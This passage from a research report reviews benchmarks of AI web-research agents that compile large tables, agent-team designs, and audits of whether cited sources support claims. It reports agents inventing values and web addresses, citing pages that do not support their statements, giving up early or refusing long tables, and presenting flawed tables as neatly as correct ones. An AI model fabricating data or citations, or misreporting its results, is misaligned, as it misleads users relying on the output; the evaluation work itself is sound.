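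Those models are now outdated, but newer agents could easily make some of the same mistakes. Recall was below precision for every system. When o3 worked alone, 63% of the cells it returned were right, but it found only 50% of the cells in the reference tables. The agents often planned too few searches or gave up early. When asked for the growth rates of all the countries in sub-Saharan Africa, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran one broad search, opened a World Bank page with a figure for the whole region, and reported that it couldn't retrieve the rest. In another task, it listed universities' rankings but never searched for their application deadlines and fees.

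Gemini also entered wrong values. It listed a grade requirement from the University of Houston's website as Harvard's, and it made up a $15 entrance fee for Everglades National Park when its search found nothing. The Harvard error is harder to catch because the number appears on a real university page about the right subject.

Repeated attempts helped with individual cells much more than with whole tables. Wong and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each task. Its best attempts averaged a cell F1 of nearly 80%, but for more than four-fifths of tasks, none of the 128 tables was completely correct. A user would do worse, because picking the best attempt requires the reference table.

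People working alone didn't do well either. Ten people did two tasks each, with unlimited time and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They got four of the twenty tables (20%) completely right, and their cell F1 was 82.4%. With so few tables, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The result still shows how strict table success is, since careful people usually get something wrong in a table this size.

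Wong and colleagues add that several people checking one another's work can get close to 100%. But the team made its reference tables the same way, so the figure partly reflects how the test was built.

### What agents scored in 2026

OpenRouter's runs, as of 11 August 2026, show large gains even though its agents had weaker tools. OpenRouter wanted to compare search engines, so the models could read only the excerpts that a search returned. They couldn't open a page or run code. The table shows the four models with Perplexity's search engine and a limit of 25 search rounds. The fourth column follows from the two before it, because a perfect table has a cell F1 of 100%.

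| Model | Cell F1 | Table success | Average cell F1 in the failed tables | Cost per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% | 80% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% | 79% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% | 71% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% | 60% | $2.14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the people who worked alone in 2025, and took 2.3 minutes per table. The comparison is rough, because the people did 20 tasks and the model did 100, which OpenRouter doesn't identify. The people could also open any page, while the model had only excerpts to work from. A coding agent that can also read whole pages and write programs would probably do better, and OpenRouter warns that its scores are lower than those of agents with these tools.

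Even so, nearly four out of five tables contained at least one error, and most of those probably had more than a few. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed tables had an average cell F1 of about 80%. In a table of 939 cells, that could mean nearly 200 missing cells and about as many wrong ones.

Oddly, the four models completed almost the same share of tables even though their cell F1 ranged from 68% to 84%. About a fifth of the tasks may be easy enough for all four models to finish, and the rest too hard for any of them, though some models get closer than others. Claude Opus 5's low cell F1 could also be partly due to a few answers that the marking program couldn't read and so scored zero.

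The search engine mattered too. With OpenAI's own engine and the same budget, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16% of the tables instead of 21%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. With an engine called Exa, it completed 11.6%.

### Right rows with wrong cells

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty systems on 228 tables about Korean subjects such as elections, sports seasons and airlines. That is more tables and many more models than in WideSearch. The agents could search, open pages and find text in them. The tables are much smaller than WideSearch's, with 8 to 46 rows and an average of 64 cells to fill in, not counting the names. One lists the winner of the top office in each of 17 provinces and major cities in 2018 and in 2022, with each winner's party, age and vote share, and the turnout.

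The two tests use similar names for scores that measure different things, which can mislead readers. Jeong uses "Item-F1" for membership F1, whereas Wong and colleagues use "item-level F1" for cell F1. An agent that listed every election winner but got every age wrong could have a perfect Item-F1 in Jeong's test, but not a perfect item-level F1 in WideSearch.

| Model | Membership F1 | Row F1 | Table success |
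|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.6% | 51.6% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.4% | 45.0% | 12.3% |

The top three are effectively tied. When Jeong ran three other systems repeatedly on 30 of the tasks, their row F1 typically varied by two to four points between runs.

These agents found most of the right rows but often filled them in wrongly. Jeong sorted the tasks by the first thing that went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 got the list of rows substantially wrong in 18% of tasks. In another 66%, it got the list essentially right but at least one cell wrong, and the remaining 16% were perfect.

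Jeong's tasks involve sets with clear official boundaries, and he kept only those for which a second AI agent had produced roughly the same list. Agents were therefore likely to do well at identifying which entities belonged, so the results don't show that they can now find the entity set reliably. The test might have excluded the travel writer's lighthouses, where two official lists disagree, and the Fresno clinics, which an agent has to find by their distance from an address.

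Jeong also found that row F1 was lower for wider tables and for tables in which each row stood for a combination of two things, such as a province and an election. The number of rows made almost no difference. Averaged over the twenty systems, row F1 was 43.5% for the easiest group of tables and 23.4% for the hardest. Part of this fall occurs because a row with more cells has more chances to contain an error. If an agent gets 90% of cells right, independently of one another, it gets 81% of rows right when each has two cells to fill and 59% when each has five. Jeong's own score for the cells in matched rows fell much less, from 56.6% to 51.0%, so the individual facts in the hard tables were only a little harder to find.

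Whether the facts are on one page or spread across several may matter more. GPT-5.5 had a row F1 of 75.1% when one page held the whole table and 50.8% when the agent had to combine several pages. The comparison exaggerates the effect because all the single-page tables were also in the easiest group. Some effect still makes sense, since an election results page lists the winners and their parties, but the agent may have to look up each winner's age in a separate biography.

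Most of the errors were real, not differences in spelling or format. Jeong had a second model recheck cells marked wrong in columns such as names and places, and accept any that meant the same as the reference. This raised row F1 by only 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine systems with published corrections. The increase was larger for strong models, and the second model accepted 35% of the GPT-5.5 cells it rechecked, so the 53.7% figure is probably a few points too low.

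### Does more searching or spending help?

Jeong concludes that neither searching more nor spending more closes the gap. Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table, more than any other system, but had one of the two lowest row F1 scores. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 33 calls per table. It cost $0.87 per table, compared with $0.23 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored nearly nine points lower.

This comparison can't show how more searching affects a given model, since a weak model may search a lot because it keeps failing to find what it needs. OpenRouter measured the effect by giving the same models different search budgets. With Perplexity's engine, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 13% of tables after one round of searching, 18% with a budget of five rounds and 21% with 25. Over the same range, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 11% to 22% and Claude Opus 5 from 10% to 20%.

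More searching helps, at least from such a low starting point, but none of the budgets got a model past 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 25-round runs cost about three times as much as its one-round runs. With OpenAI's own engine, table success rose from 13% with one round to 17% with five, and was 16% with 25.

Choosing a more expensive model helped even less. Claude Opus 5 cost 21 times as much per table as DeepSeek V4 Flash but completed the same share of tables, and its cell F1 was nine points lower.

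### Why one table in five is hard to reach

Suppose an agent gets each cell right with probability p and its errors are independent, so that a mistake in one cell says nothing about the next. The chance that all n cells in a table are right is then pⁿ. For an average English table in WideSearch, n is 939. Table success of 20% requires

p⁹³⁹ = 0.20, so p = 0.20^(1/939) ≈ 0.9983.

The agent would need to get 99.83% of cells right, which is about 1.6 errors per table. For an average Chinese table, with 2,001 cells, it would need to get 99.92% right.

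GPT-5.6 Sol's table success was a little above 20%, but its cell F1 was only 84%. F1 isn't quite the same as per-cell accuracy, but the difference is far too small to matter here. If errors were independent at that rate, a table of 100 cells would be perfect about once in 37 million attempts, and only two of the 100 English tables have 100 cells or fewer. Ko-WideSearch has the same discrepancy. With 64 cells per table and independent errors, GPT-5.5 would need about 97.5% accuracy per cell to reach its 19.3% table success, but it got only 74.3% on Jeong's cell score.

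The observed scores are possible only if the errors cluster, so that some tables are perfect and others have a great many mistakes. Such clustering is expected, given how agents work. If a single official page contains all the values, an agent that finds it may get the whole table right. An agent that misunderstands a column heading, or can't find a source for that column's values, may get the column wrong in every row.

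The 84% average is therefore a poor description of any one table. About a fifth of the tables were perfect, and the rest averaged 80%. A user with one table needs to know which kind it is, and the clinic answer shows that an agent can present a bad table as neatly as a good one.

Because errors cluster, a new model can also raise the average score without producing more perfect tables. If it fixes half the errors in tables that had 200, its cell F1 rises a lot but its table success doesn't change. That improvement may help a lot with getting a rough picture of a market, but little with tasks that need every row, such as counting how many countries have passed a law.

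### Tests with shorter answers, and the newest models

Agents score much higher when the answer is a single fact. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 questions with short answers that are difficult to find. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% when it worked alone and 93.3% when several agents worked together. In *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, OpenAI reported 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

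GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered about nine in ten BrowseComp questions but completed only about one in five of OpenRouter's tables. The difference in tools exaggerates the gap. But an agent that is right about single facts nine times out of ten would probably still make errors in a table of several hundred facts, so a high BrowseComp score doesn't guarantee a complete database.

Agents have improved quickly at questions that have one answer. In EconWebArena, a 2025 test in which agents look up economic figures on real websites, the best agent completed 46.9% of the tasks, compared with 93.3% for people. The models available now are much stronger, so the agents' score is out of date.

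DeepSearchQA lies between BrowseComp and WideSearch. Some of its 900 questions ask for a short list, and F1 scoring penalizes both missing and extra answers. A typical list question might ask for the three countries with the most offshore wind power. An agent that can list three countries correctly may still struggle to list 300 items with six facts about each.

A model's score also depends on its harness. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) explains how to set one up for DeepSearchQA and BrowseComp. In this harness, Claude writes Python programs that search the web and fetch pages, and only what the programs print enters its context window. One question can involve more than 50 pages, which would otherwise fill the window with mostly unneeded text.

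Small faults in the harness can lower scores a lot. When the harness shortens a long conversation, the summary may keep the agent's findings but omit the question it was answering. The agent then often asks the user to repeat the question and scores zero. A search service can also start refusing requests without causing an error that stops the run. Li considers the set-up a common reason outsiders get lower scores than Anthropic. The set-up may explain part of Claude Opus 5's poor cell F1 in OpenRouter's runs, where all the models had the same restricted tools.

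The newest models are missing from both table tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. OpenRouter's snapshot of 21 November still had only the four models from August, so it omits Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The newest models in Jeong's tests are from the first half of the year.

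These newer models would probably complete more tables. Best table success rose from between 5% and 7% in the original WideSearch tests to 22% in August 2026, even though OpenRouter's agents couldn't open web pages. Some recent changes should help with long tables in particular. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes as its context window fills and search earlier parts of its work, so it is less likely to lose a value it read hours ago. How much this adds to table success is unknown.

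### Where the tests differ from real work

The biggest limitation of these table tests for this report is that none of the agents could write programs. Wong and colleagues and Jeong tested agents that could search and read pages, while OpenRouter's agents could only search. A short script could have filled every row of the World Bank task that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, because the bank offers its growth figures as a download. A script would help much less with tables whose facts are scattered across hundreds of differently designed websites.

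The agents also had to put the whole table in their final answer, and in 2025 some refused because it was too long. A coding agent can save each row to a file as it goes and use a program to count the rows at the end, which should prevent some omissions.

In other ways the tests are easier than real work. The annotators rewrote vague questions until they were clear, specified the columns, and chose public facts that don't change. A real user may want current prices, may not have decided what counts as a competitor, and may ask for facts nobody has published. WideSearch tasks always have an answer, so they give little idea of how an agent behaves when it should leave a cell blank.

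The reference tables can also be wrong, as they were in the scientific databases that agents helped to correct. Table success is extremely sensitive to these errors. If each reference cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 39% of tables with 939 cells would be free of errors, so an agent that made no mistakes would score 39%. Errors in reference tables probably cluster too, so the actual maximum score may be much higher, but it is unlikely to be 100%.

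The marking also adds some uncertainty. Wong and colleagues found that their program's verdicts agreed with those of human experts about 98% of the time. This is good enough for cell F1, but 2% of 939 cells is about 19, and one wrong verdict is enough to fail a perfect table. Some of the failures may therefore be the program's mistakes.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. WideSearch's questions are public, and a model trained after August 2025 may have seen them with the answers. Wong and colleagues removed tasks that models could answer from memory, but they could only check the models available at the time. An agent can also find the answers during the test if its search engine has indexed a page that contains them. For this reason, Jeong shares most of his data only on request.

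OpenRouter acknowledges that memorisation can inflate its scores, but argues that comparisons between search engines remain meaningful because the model is the same. That holds for answers the model memorised in training, but not for answers it finds by searching, since one engine may have indexed the posted tables and another may not. With table success at 22% or lower, agents evidently rarely copied whole reference tables, but they could have copied some cells. OpenRouter could check this by searching its logs for excerpts from pages that contain the test's answers.

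## Experiments on dividing and organising the work

Most of the agents in those tests worked alone and kept the whole job in one conversation. Several research groups have tried to improve on this by splitting a table among agents or storing the unfinished table outside the conversation, and one group trained a team of agents together. Nearly all the groups tested their systems on WideSearch, so their scores are roughly comparable.

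### Why a single agent loses its place

A plain agent's only record of its progress is its conversation, which holds every plan, search result and page so far. Before each step, it has to work out from that text which rows it has found and which cells are still empty. This is easy for a table of four lighthouses, but a table of 300 firms with six facts about each has 1,800 cells to track, and the useful lines are scattered among pages the agent no longer needs.

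*Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gets worse as the search goes on, because models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long context. The agent may then repeat a search, drop something it had already found, or stop while cells are still empty.

*A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires listing the top ten people on Forbes's list of billionaires for each year from 2019 to 2024, or 60 rows in all. A general-purpose system with several agents worked through the years in order, gradually overwrote its earlier findings, and never produced a valid table. Having several agents therefore isn't enough if they work in sequence and share a muddled record.

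### Splitting the table among several agents

In the usual arrangement, a lead agent divides up the job and helpers do the searching. Each helper starts a fresh conversation that contains only its own part of the table, and the helpers can work at the same time. Wong and colleagues tried this with seven models in the original WideSearch study. These are the average scores for four of them, as Chen and colleagues reproduce them:

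| Model (2025) | Cell F1 alone | Cell F1 in a team | Table success alone | Table success in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0% | 57.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.6% | 57.3% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Cell F1 rose for all seven models, by three to seven points. Table success rose for six of them but stayed very low.

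Splitting the work can also worsen results. When Lan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in a team, its cell F1 fell from 49.9% to 45.7%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning rose from 48.6% to 56.6%. The lead agent has to write clear instructions and merge what the other agents return, and Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been bad at this.

A-MapReduce makes the division more systematic. It is named after MapReduce, which processes large datasets by applying the same operation to many pieces in parallel and then combining the results. The lead agent searches for the full list of entities and puts them in a matrix, one per row, with any information it already has about each. It then writes a question with blanks, such as "How tall is the tower at ___, and when was it first lit?", and the harness fills in the blanks from the matrix. The lead agent also decides how to group the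 rows. The helpers research their groups in parallel, and the harness merges their answers. In a repair round, the system searches again only for the missing cells.

In the billionaires task, dividing the work by year was faster, cheaper and slightly more accurate than dividing it by row. Giving each of the 60 rows its own helper took 39 minutes, cost $1.56 and reached a cell F1 of 76%. Using six helpers, one for each year, took 32 minutes, cost $1.20 and reached 79%. The likely reason is that all ten people in a given year are on the same list.

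With GPT-5 mini, A-MapReduce reached a cell F1 of 67.8% and completed 7.5% of tables. Flash-Searcher, another system that runs searches in parallel, got 55.0% and 6.4% with the same model. But A-MapReduce kept notes on earlier test tasks and used their official scores, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, to decide which ways of dividing the work had gone well. The agents never saw the reference tables, but the scores came from them. The fairer figure is A-MapReduce's cell F1 without these notes, 64.6%, which is still almost ten points above Flash-Searcher's.

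The method has two weaknesses that matter for checking a database. An entity missing from the matrix gets no helper, so an agent that started from the Marrow tourist board's list could research every row carefully and still leave out Gull Bank. If a helper twice fails to return usable output, the harness fills its rows with blanks, and a reader can't tell those blanks from facts that nobody has published. Afonso and colleagues' gap records prevent this confusion.

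### Learning how to divide a table

*Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest table success. Its lead agent, which runs on GPT-5 mini, sends out up to ten Gemini 3 Flash workers, each with 10 to 20 items to research. The workers share a document called a workboard, where each writes only in its own section but can read the others. This lets a worker skip work that another worker has done or reuse a good source, but it could also spread a bad source or a shortcut.

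Before the test, the system practised on 20 tasks with known answers. After each one, a model compared the result with the reference table and wrote down general lessons about dividing the work.

These lessons helped with the task of listing more than 530 Taylor Swift concerts. Without them, the lead agent divided the concerts by date and gave one worker everything from 2019 to 2023, including the first part of a very large tour. The team found 234 rows. The lessons were to divide the concerts by tour, split the largest tours by region, and reserve one worker for finding gaps. With them, the lead agent submitted 556 rows, with a row F1 of 93.8%.

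| Set-up | Cell F1 | Table success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 31.6% | 3.0% |
| Full Web2BigTable | 80.1% | 38.5% |
| Without the lessons on dividing work | 62.9% | 7.0% |
| Without the workboard | 73.5% | 27.5% |
| Without new skills for the workers | 76.4% | 33.0% |

Web2BigTable used cheap models and reached a table success of 38.5%, far above the 22% that OpenRouter's best agent reached in August 2026. But a user with a new table probably shouldn't expect a similar result, because Huang and colleagues made the 20 practice tasks by altering tasks from the test itself, for instance by changing the period covered. They tried to keep specific facts out of the lessons, but the lesson that helped with the concerts gives "tours" as its first example of something to divide by. The 7.0% that the team managed without the lessons is a safer guide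 to an unfamiliar table.

Part of the apparent gain over a single agent may also come from a weak baseline. GPT-5 mini alone had a cell F1 of 33.3%, but the same model scored 51.3% when Chen and colleagues ran it in Smolagents, a general agent library.

The scoring also has a problem. In the concert example, Huang and colleagues give GPT-5 mini a cell F1 of 71.3% for a table with only 81 rows. By WideSearch's formula, a table with so few of the required rows couldn't score above about 26%, even if every cell in it were correct. Perhaps they scored only the matched rows here, but the discrepancy makes their other cell scores harder to trust. This problem is less likely to affect table success, because a table fails if even one row is missing.

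### Keeping the unfinished table in a database

Table-as-Search keeps the record of progress in a database table instead of in the conversation. The lead agent creates the table and turns the request into its columns. Some columns identify the entity, some hold conditions it must meet, and the rest hold the facts the user wants. An empty cell means the search isn't finished, while "N/A" means the cell needs no search.

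The lead agent then repeats a short cycle:

1. If the table has too few suitable entities, it sends helpers to look for more, each with a different search strategy, and they add rows.
2. If there are enough entities but some cells are empty, it asks the database for the incomplete rows and sends a helper to work on each.
3. It checks whether the table is full, and stops if it is or if it has reached a limit on steps or time.

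The condition columns are meant to stop an agent from accepting a partial match. One question asked for a singer who met several conditions, including releasing a first album at about 22. A plain agent found Hu Xia, who met some of them, and stopped. He had released his first album at 20, and a column for that condition exposed the mismatch.

Lan and colleagues compared the same models in a team with and without the table. With the table, cell F1 rose from 56.6% to 60.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 45.7% to 52.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemini, this gain was larger than the loss from splitting the work. Both precision and recall improved for Claude, which suggests that the empty cells did not encourage guessing. Success on whole tables rose by only 0.3 points for each model.

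The benefit was greater for large tables. On tables with more than 1,500 cells, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cell F1 rose from 21.4% in a plain team to 32.3% with the database, which is still low.

Lan and colleagues also wrote 20 business tasks in which the agent had to judge what belonged. One was to find 30 merchants that sell Adidas sneakers in Spain at competitive prices and have experience selling to consumers, with contact details for each. Splitting the work made almost no difference to finding the right entries, with a membership F1 of 39.5% for a single agent and 39.3% for a team. Adding the table raised it to 55.9%. The reference lists came partly from the outputs of the systems under test, and there were only 20 tasks. But these tasks are closer to ordinary database work than tests with official lists are, and the results suggest that agents need somewhere to record why each candidate qualifies.

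### Training a team together

The systems described so far use models as their developers released them, but Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as both the lead agent and its helpers. The lead agent can't search. Its only tool assigns tasks to up to ten helpers at a time, which keeps web pages out of the lead agent's context.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The team attempts each practice question several times. Each attempt gets a reward R, based mainly on how well its table matches the reference, and the training signal is

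A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward for that question's attempts and σ is their standard deviation. Attempts that beat the average get a positive signal. Every agent in an attempt gets the same one, so training can discourage a helper that did its own part well if the lead agent spoiled the result. To stop the lead agent from adding useless helpers, the method also averages over the agents in each attempt, so that a large team doesn't count for more than a small one.

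The cell F1 scores on WideSearch allow an unusually clear comparison, because Xu and colleagues also trained a single agent on the same data:

| | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Working in a team added 11 or 12 points, and training added 8 or 9. The two gains add up, so there is little sign here that training helps a team more than it helps a lone agent. The trained team's cell F1 was close to that of DeepSeek-R1 working alone, a model nearly 170 times larger, but the team completed only 0.4% of the tables.

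Training let the lead agent benefit from more helpers. The untrained model's scores rose as it got more helpers but fell at ten, probably because the lead agent couldn't reconcile their conflicting answers. The trained team's scores were still rising at ten.

Both this experiment and Table-as-Search tested weaker models in each role. When Lan and colleagues gave the lead agent a much weaker model, membership F1 fell by 25 points. Weakening the helpers instead lowered membership F1 by only 3 points but row F1 by 22. Xu and colleagues likewise found that better helpers raised row F1 more than a better lead agent did. So a weak lead agent mostly leaves out rows, while weak helpers fill them in wrongly. Using cheaper helpers may therefore produce a table that looks complete but needs more checking.

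### Organising the findings

Agents also make mistakes after they have found the information. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on 110 tasks in which they research something on the live web and then make a document, slide deck or spreadsheet. The 45 spreadsheet tasks include travel plans and apartment searches. An evaluation program grades each result on an average of about 25 checks.

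The best agent was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. It passed every check in 2.7% of the tasks, and all of those were document tasks. None of its spreadsheets passed every check, though they passed 68% of their checks on average.

Comet usually structured its spreadsheets correctly. They passed 97% of the checks on structure, such as whether the required columns existed and were in order, and 88% of the checks that needed an exact match. They passed only 63% of the checks that allowed approximate matches and 67% of those that a model judged. Gill and colleagues also describe formula errors, misplaced formulas and inconsistent tables.

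The complete failure on spreadsheets is partly due to missing browsing records. Of Comet's 392 failed spreadsheet checks, 104 concerned which websites it had visited, and nobody could score them without a record. A good spreadsheet could fail for that reason alone. The graders are also imperfect, agreeing with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled checks. The paper's title somewhat understates the difficulty of searching, since Comet also failed about a third of the checks on retrieving information.

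These agents worked by clicking and typing in Google's office programs. A coding agent can write its rows to a file with a few lines of code, so it should misplace fewer formulas, though the numbers it enters could still be wrong.

### Does writing programs help?

None of these experiments isolates the advantage of being able to write programs.

Web2BigTable comes closest to measuring what code contributes. Its workers can use a command line, write Python scripts and repair scripts that fail. Removing their ability to acquire and repair skills lowered cell F1 by 3.7 points and table success by 5.5. But these drops are weak evidence of what code itself contributed, because some of the skills were written advice rather than programs, others came ready-made from a catalogue, and the workers kept their command line throughout.

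Table-as-Search indirectly supports using programs to organise the work. Its database can count rows exactly and list every one with empty cells, however long the conversation gets. A coding agent can do the same with an ordinary file and a short script. This doesn't show that writing scrapers would also help the agent collect data. That probably depends on whether the facts are in one official download or scattered across many websites.

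A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks and budget, with and without permission to run code. It should report results for the two kinds of table separately, because an average could hide that running code helps a lot with one kind and not at all with the other.

### Which gains survive an equal budget?

A team can read more pages than one agent, so it might do better simply because it does more work. Most of these comparisons change the instructions and the amount of searching together:

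| Comparison | Gain in cell F1 | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Table-as-Search and a plain team | 3.9 to 7.0 points | Instructions and database tools |
| A-MapReduce without its notes and Flash-Searcher | 9.7 points | The whole harness, and 21% more time |
| Web2BigTable without its lessons and GPT-5 mini alone | 29.6 points | Up to ten workers, running a second model |
| WideSeek-R1 and the trained single agent | 11.9 points | In training, up to 2,000 helper turns, against 50 turns |

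The gain from keeping a table in a database seems most likely to remain when costs are equal. Lan and colleagues grouped tasks by the number of tool calls they needed. In every group, the better of two attempts by a team with the table beat the best of four by a team without it, using about the same number of calls or fewer. This analysis covered at most 50 WideSearch tasks. Equal tool calls also don't guarantee equal cost, because the price depends on how much text the model reads.

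The evidence for splitting the work is less direct. Xu and colleagues gave a single untrained Qwen3-4B more and more turns, but its score soon levelled off because its context was full, so it could not have made good use of a team's budget. This supports splitting the work, but the model was very small. A larger model that saves its findings to a file might keep improving for much longer.

A-MapReduce with its notes was better and faster than the systems Chen and colleagues timed it against, so extra time doesn't explain its lead. Much of the saving came from the notes, however, since removing them in a separate comparison raised the cost per table from $0.60 to $1.05. Web2BigTable beat a single agent, but no test gave the two equal budgets. The effect of its lessons is a little easier to judge, because the team used the same models and the same maximum number of workers with and without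 them.

All these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken. In OpenRouter's runs, GPT-5.6 Luna, without any of these methods for dividing the work, had a slightly higher cell F1 than the full Web2BigTable system, although Web2BigTable completed more tables. Newer models may need less help keeping track of where they are in a long table, so these methods could now produce smaller gains than they did with older models.

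## How often the cited source supports the recorded value

The table tests score an agent's values against a reference table, but someone who commissions a new database doesn't have one. They have to check whether the sources the agent cited contain the values. Researchers have done this for many web-searching systems, but most of those systems write reports with links, which is a somewhat different task from filling in cells.

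### Five kinds of error

A recorded value can go wrong in several ways, and a check that exposes one error may miss another. On Marrow, the errors might look like this:

| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The agent cites a 2024 supplement to the coastguard's register, which never existed | Opening the link |
| Real source without the value | The agent cites the register for the year Cape Orrin was first lit, but the register doesn't give years | Reading the page |
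| Misread value | The register gives Harrow Rock's height as 92 ft, and the agent records 92 metres | Comparing the cell with the passage |
| Right value from a poor source | The agent cites a hobbyist's page from 2009 to show that visitors may climb Cape Orrin, which happens to be still true | Asking who wrote the page, and when |
| Value wrongly reported as absent | After one search, the agent writes "not found" for the year Gull Bank was first lit, but an old harbour report gives it | Searching again |

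A correct value from a poor source does no harm now, but the same page may supply a wrong value at the next update. When an agent wrongly reports that a value is absent, the error is harder to catch because the cell cites no source to check.

### Dead and invented links

A program can find dead links without analyzing the pages' content. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

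By this measure, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research was the worst. Up to another 6.6% had existed but gone offline. OpenAI's deep-research agent invented only 3.5%, a lower share than six of the eight simpler search systems, so longer research doesn't necessarily lead to more invented addresses.

The researchers call their figures lower bounds, partly because they excluded addresses that blocked their program. But they also counted a real page as invented if it had gone offline and the archive had never saved it, so the figures could be too high.

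In a second test, of 168,021 web addresses from three models, 8.2% failed to open. The rate also varies by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

These errors are easy to reduce. When Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch gave the same three providers' models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs, but most of those links worked in a real browser. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept returning addresses the tool had flagged.

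### Live links that don't support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on questions drawn from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers calibrated these judgments by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

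| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a relevant page, but about half the time the judge found that the page didn't support the sentence citing it. The judge gave a zero whether the page contradicted the facts, omitted them or left the matter uncertain, so the results don't show how many failures were misreadings and how many were citations to a page without the value.

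The method probably makes the models look worse than they are. If a passage ended with one link, the program applied that link to every earlier sentence without one, including sentences the page may not have been meant to support. The relevance judge also received only 5,000 characters of each page, and a government register can be far longer. If the fact judge worked from the same extract, it would have rejected any fact that appeared further down.

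Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could use to search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that too much information makes it harder for a model to match facts to sources. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The samples also seem small, since the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with about 50 citations at most settings. The result still adds to the case for saving each value as soon as the agent reads it.

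Audits of earlier systems gave similar figures. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across generative search engines and deep-research agents. The Decoder reports that the best of 13 research agents in another test, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, got 66% of its citations right. The tasks and judges differed, so the similar figures don't show that systems stopped improving between 2025 and 2026. None of these audits covers the models released since the summer of 2026.

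Cited sources might support database values more often than report sentences, because a cell holds one value, while a sentence may combine several facts, any of which the source may not support. The AI-policy dataset described earlier had a higher support rate than any of these report-writing models. However, its agent had to supply a quotation for each event, as Afonso and colleagues' citation contract also requires, and many agents supply only a link.

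*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats the measured rate of unsupported citations as depending on both the agent's output and the automated judge. Suppose that 10% of citations are bad, and that the judge gets one in ten verdicts wrong on good and bad citations alike. It correctly rejects 9% of all citations and wrongly rejects another 9%, so it reports a rate of 18%. If half the citations are bad, the same judge reports 50% because its mistakes cancel out. Random mistakes by the judge therefore matter most for good databases and can't explain away GPT-5.4's poor score, though a fault that always skews verdicts in one direction, such as reading only part of each page, could.

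The paper proposes testing the judge on citations that people have already labelled, then setting its threshold so that it should catch a chosen share of the bad ones, say 90%. A weak judge will then also flag many good citations, which a person will have to read.

Even a judge that could always tell whether a page supports a value would accept a correct quotation from an unreliable page. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. So there is no good estimate of how often agents take values from poor or outdated pages, or from pages written to deceive them.

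### News questions in six languages

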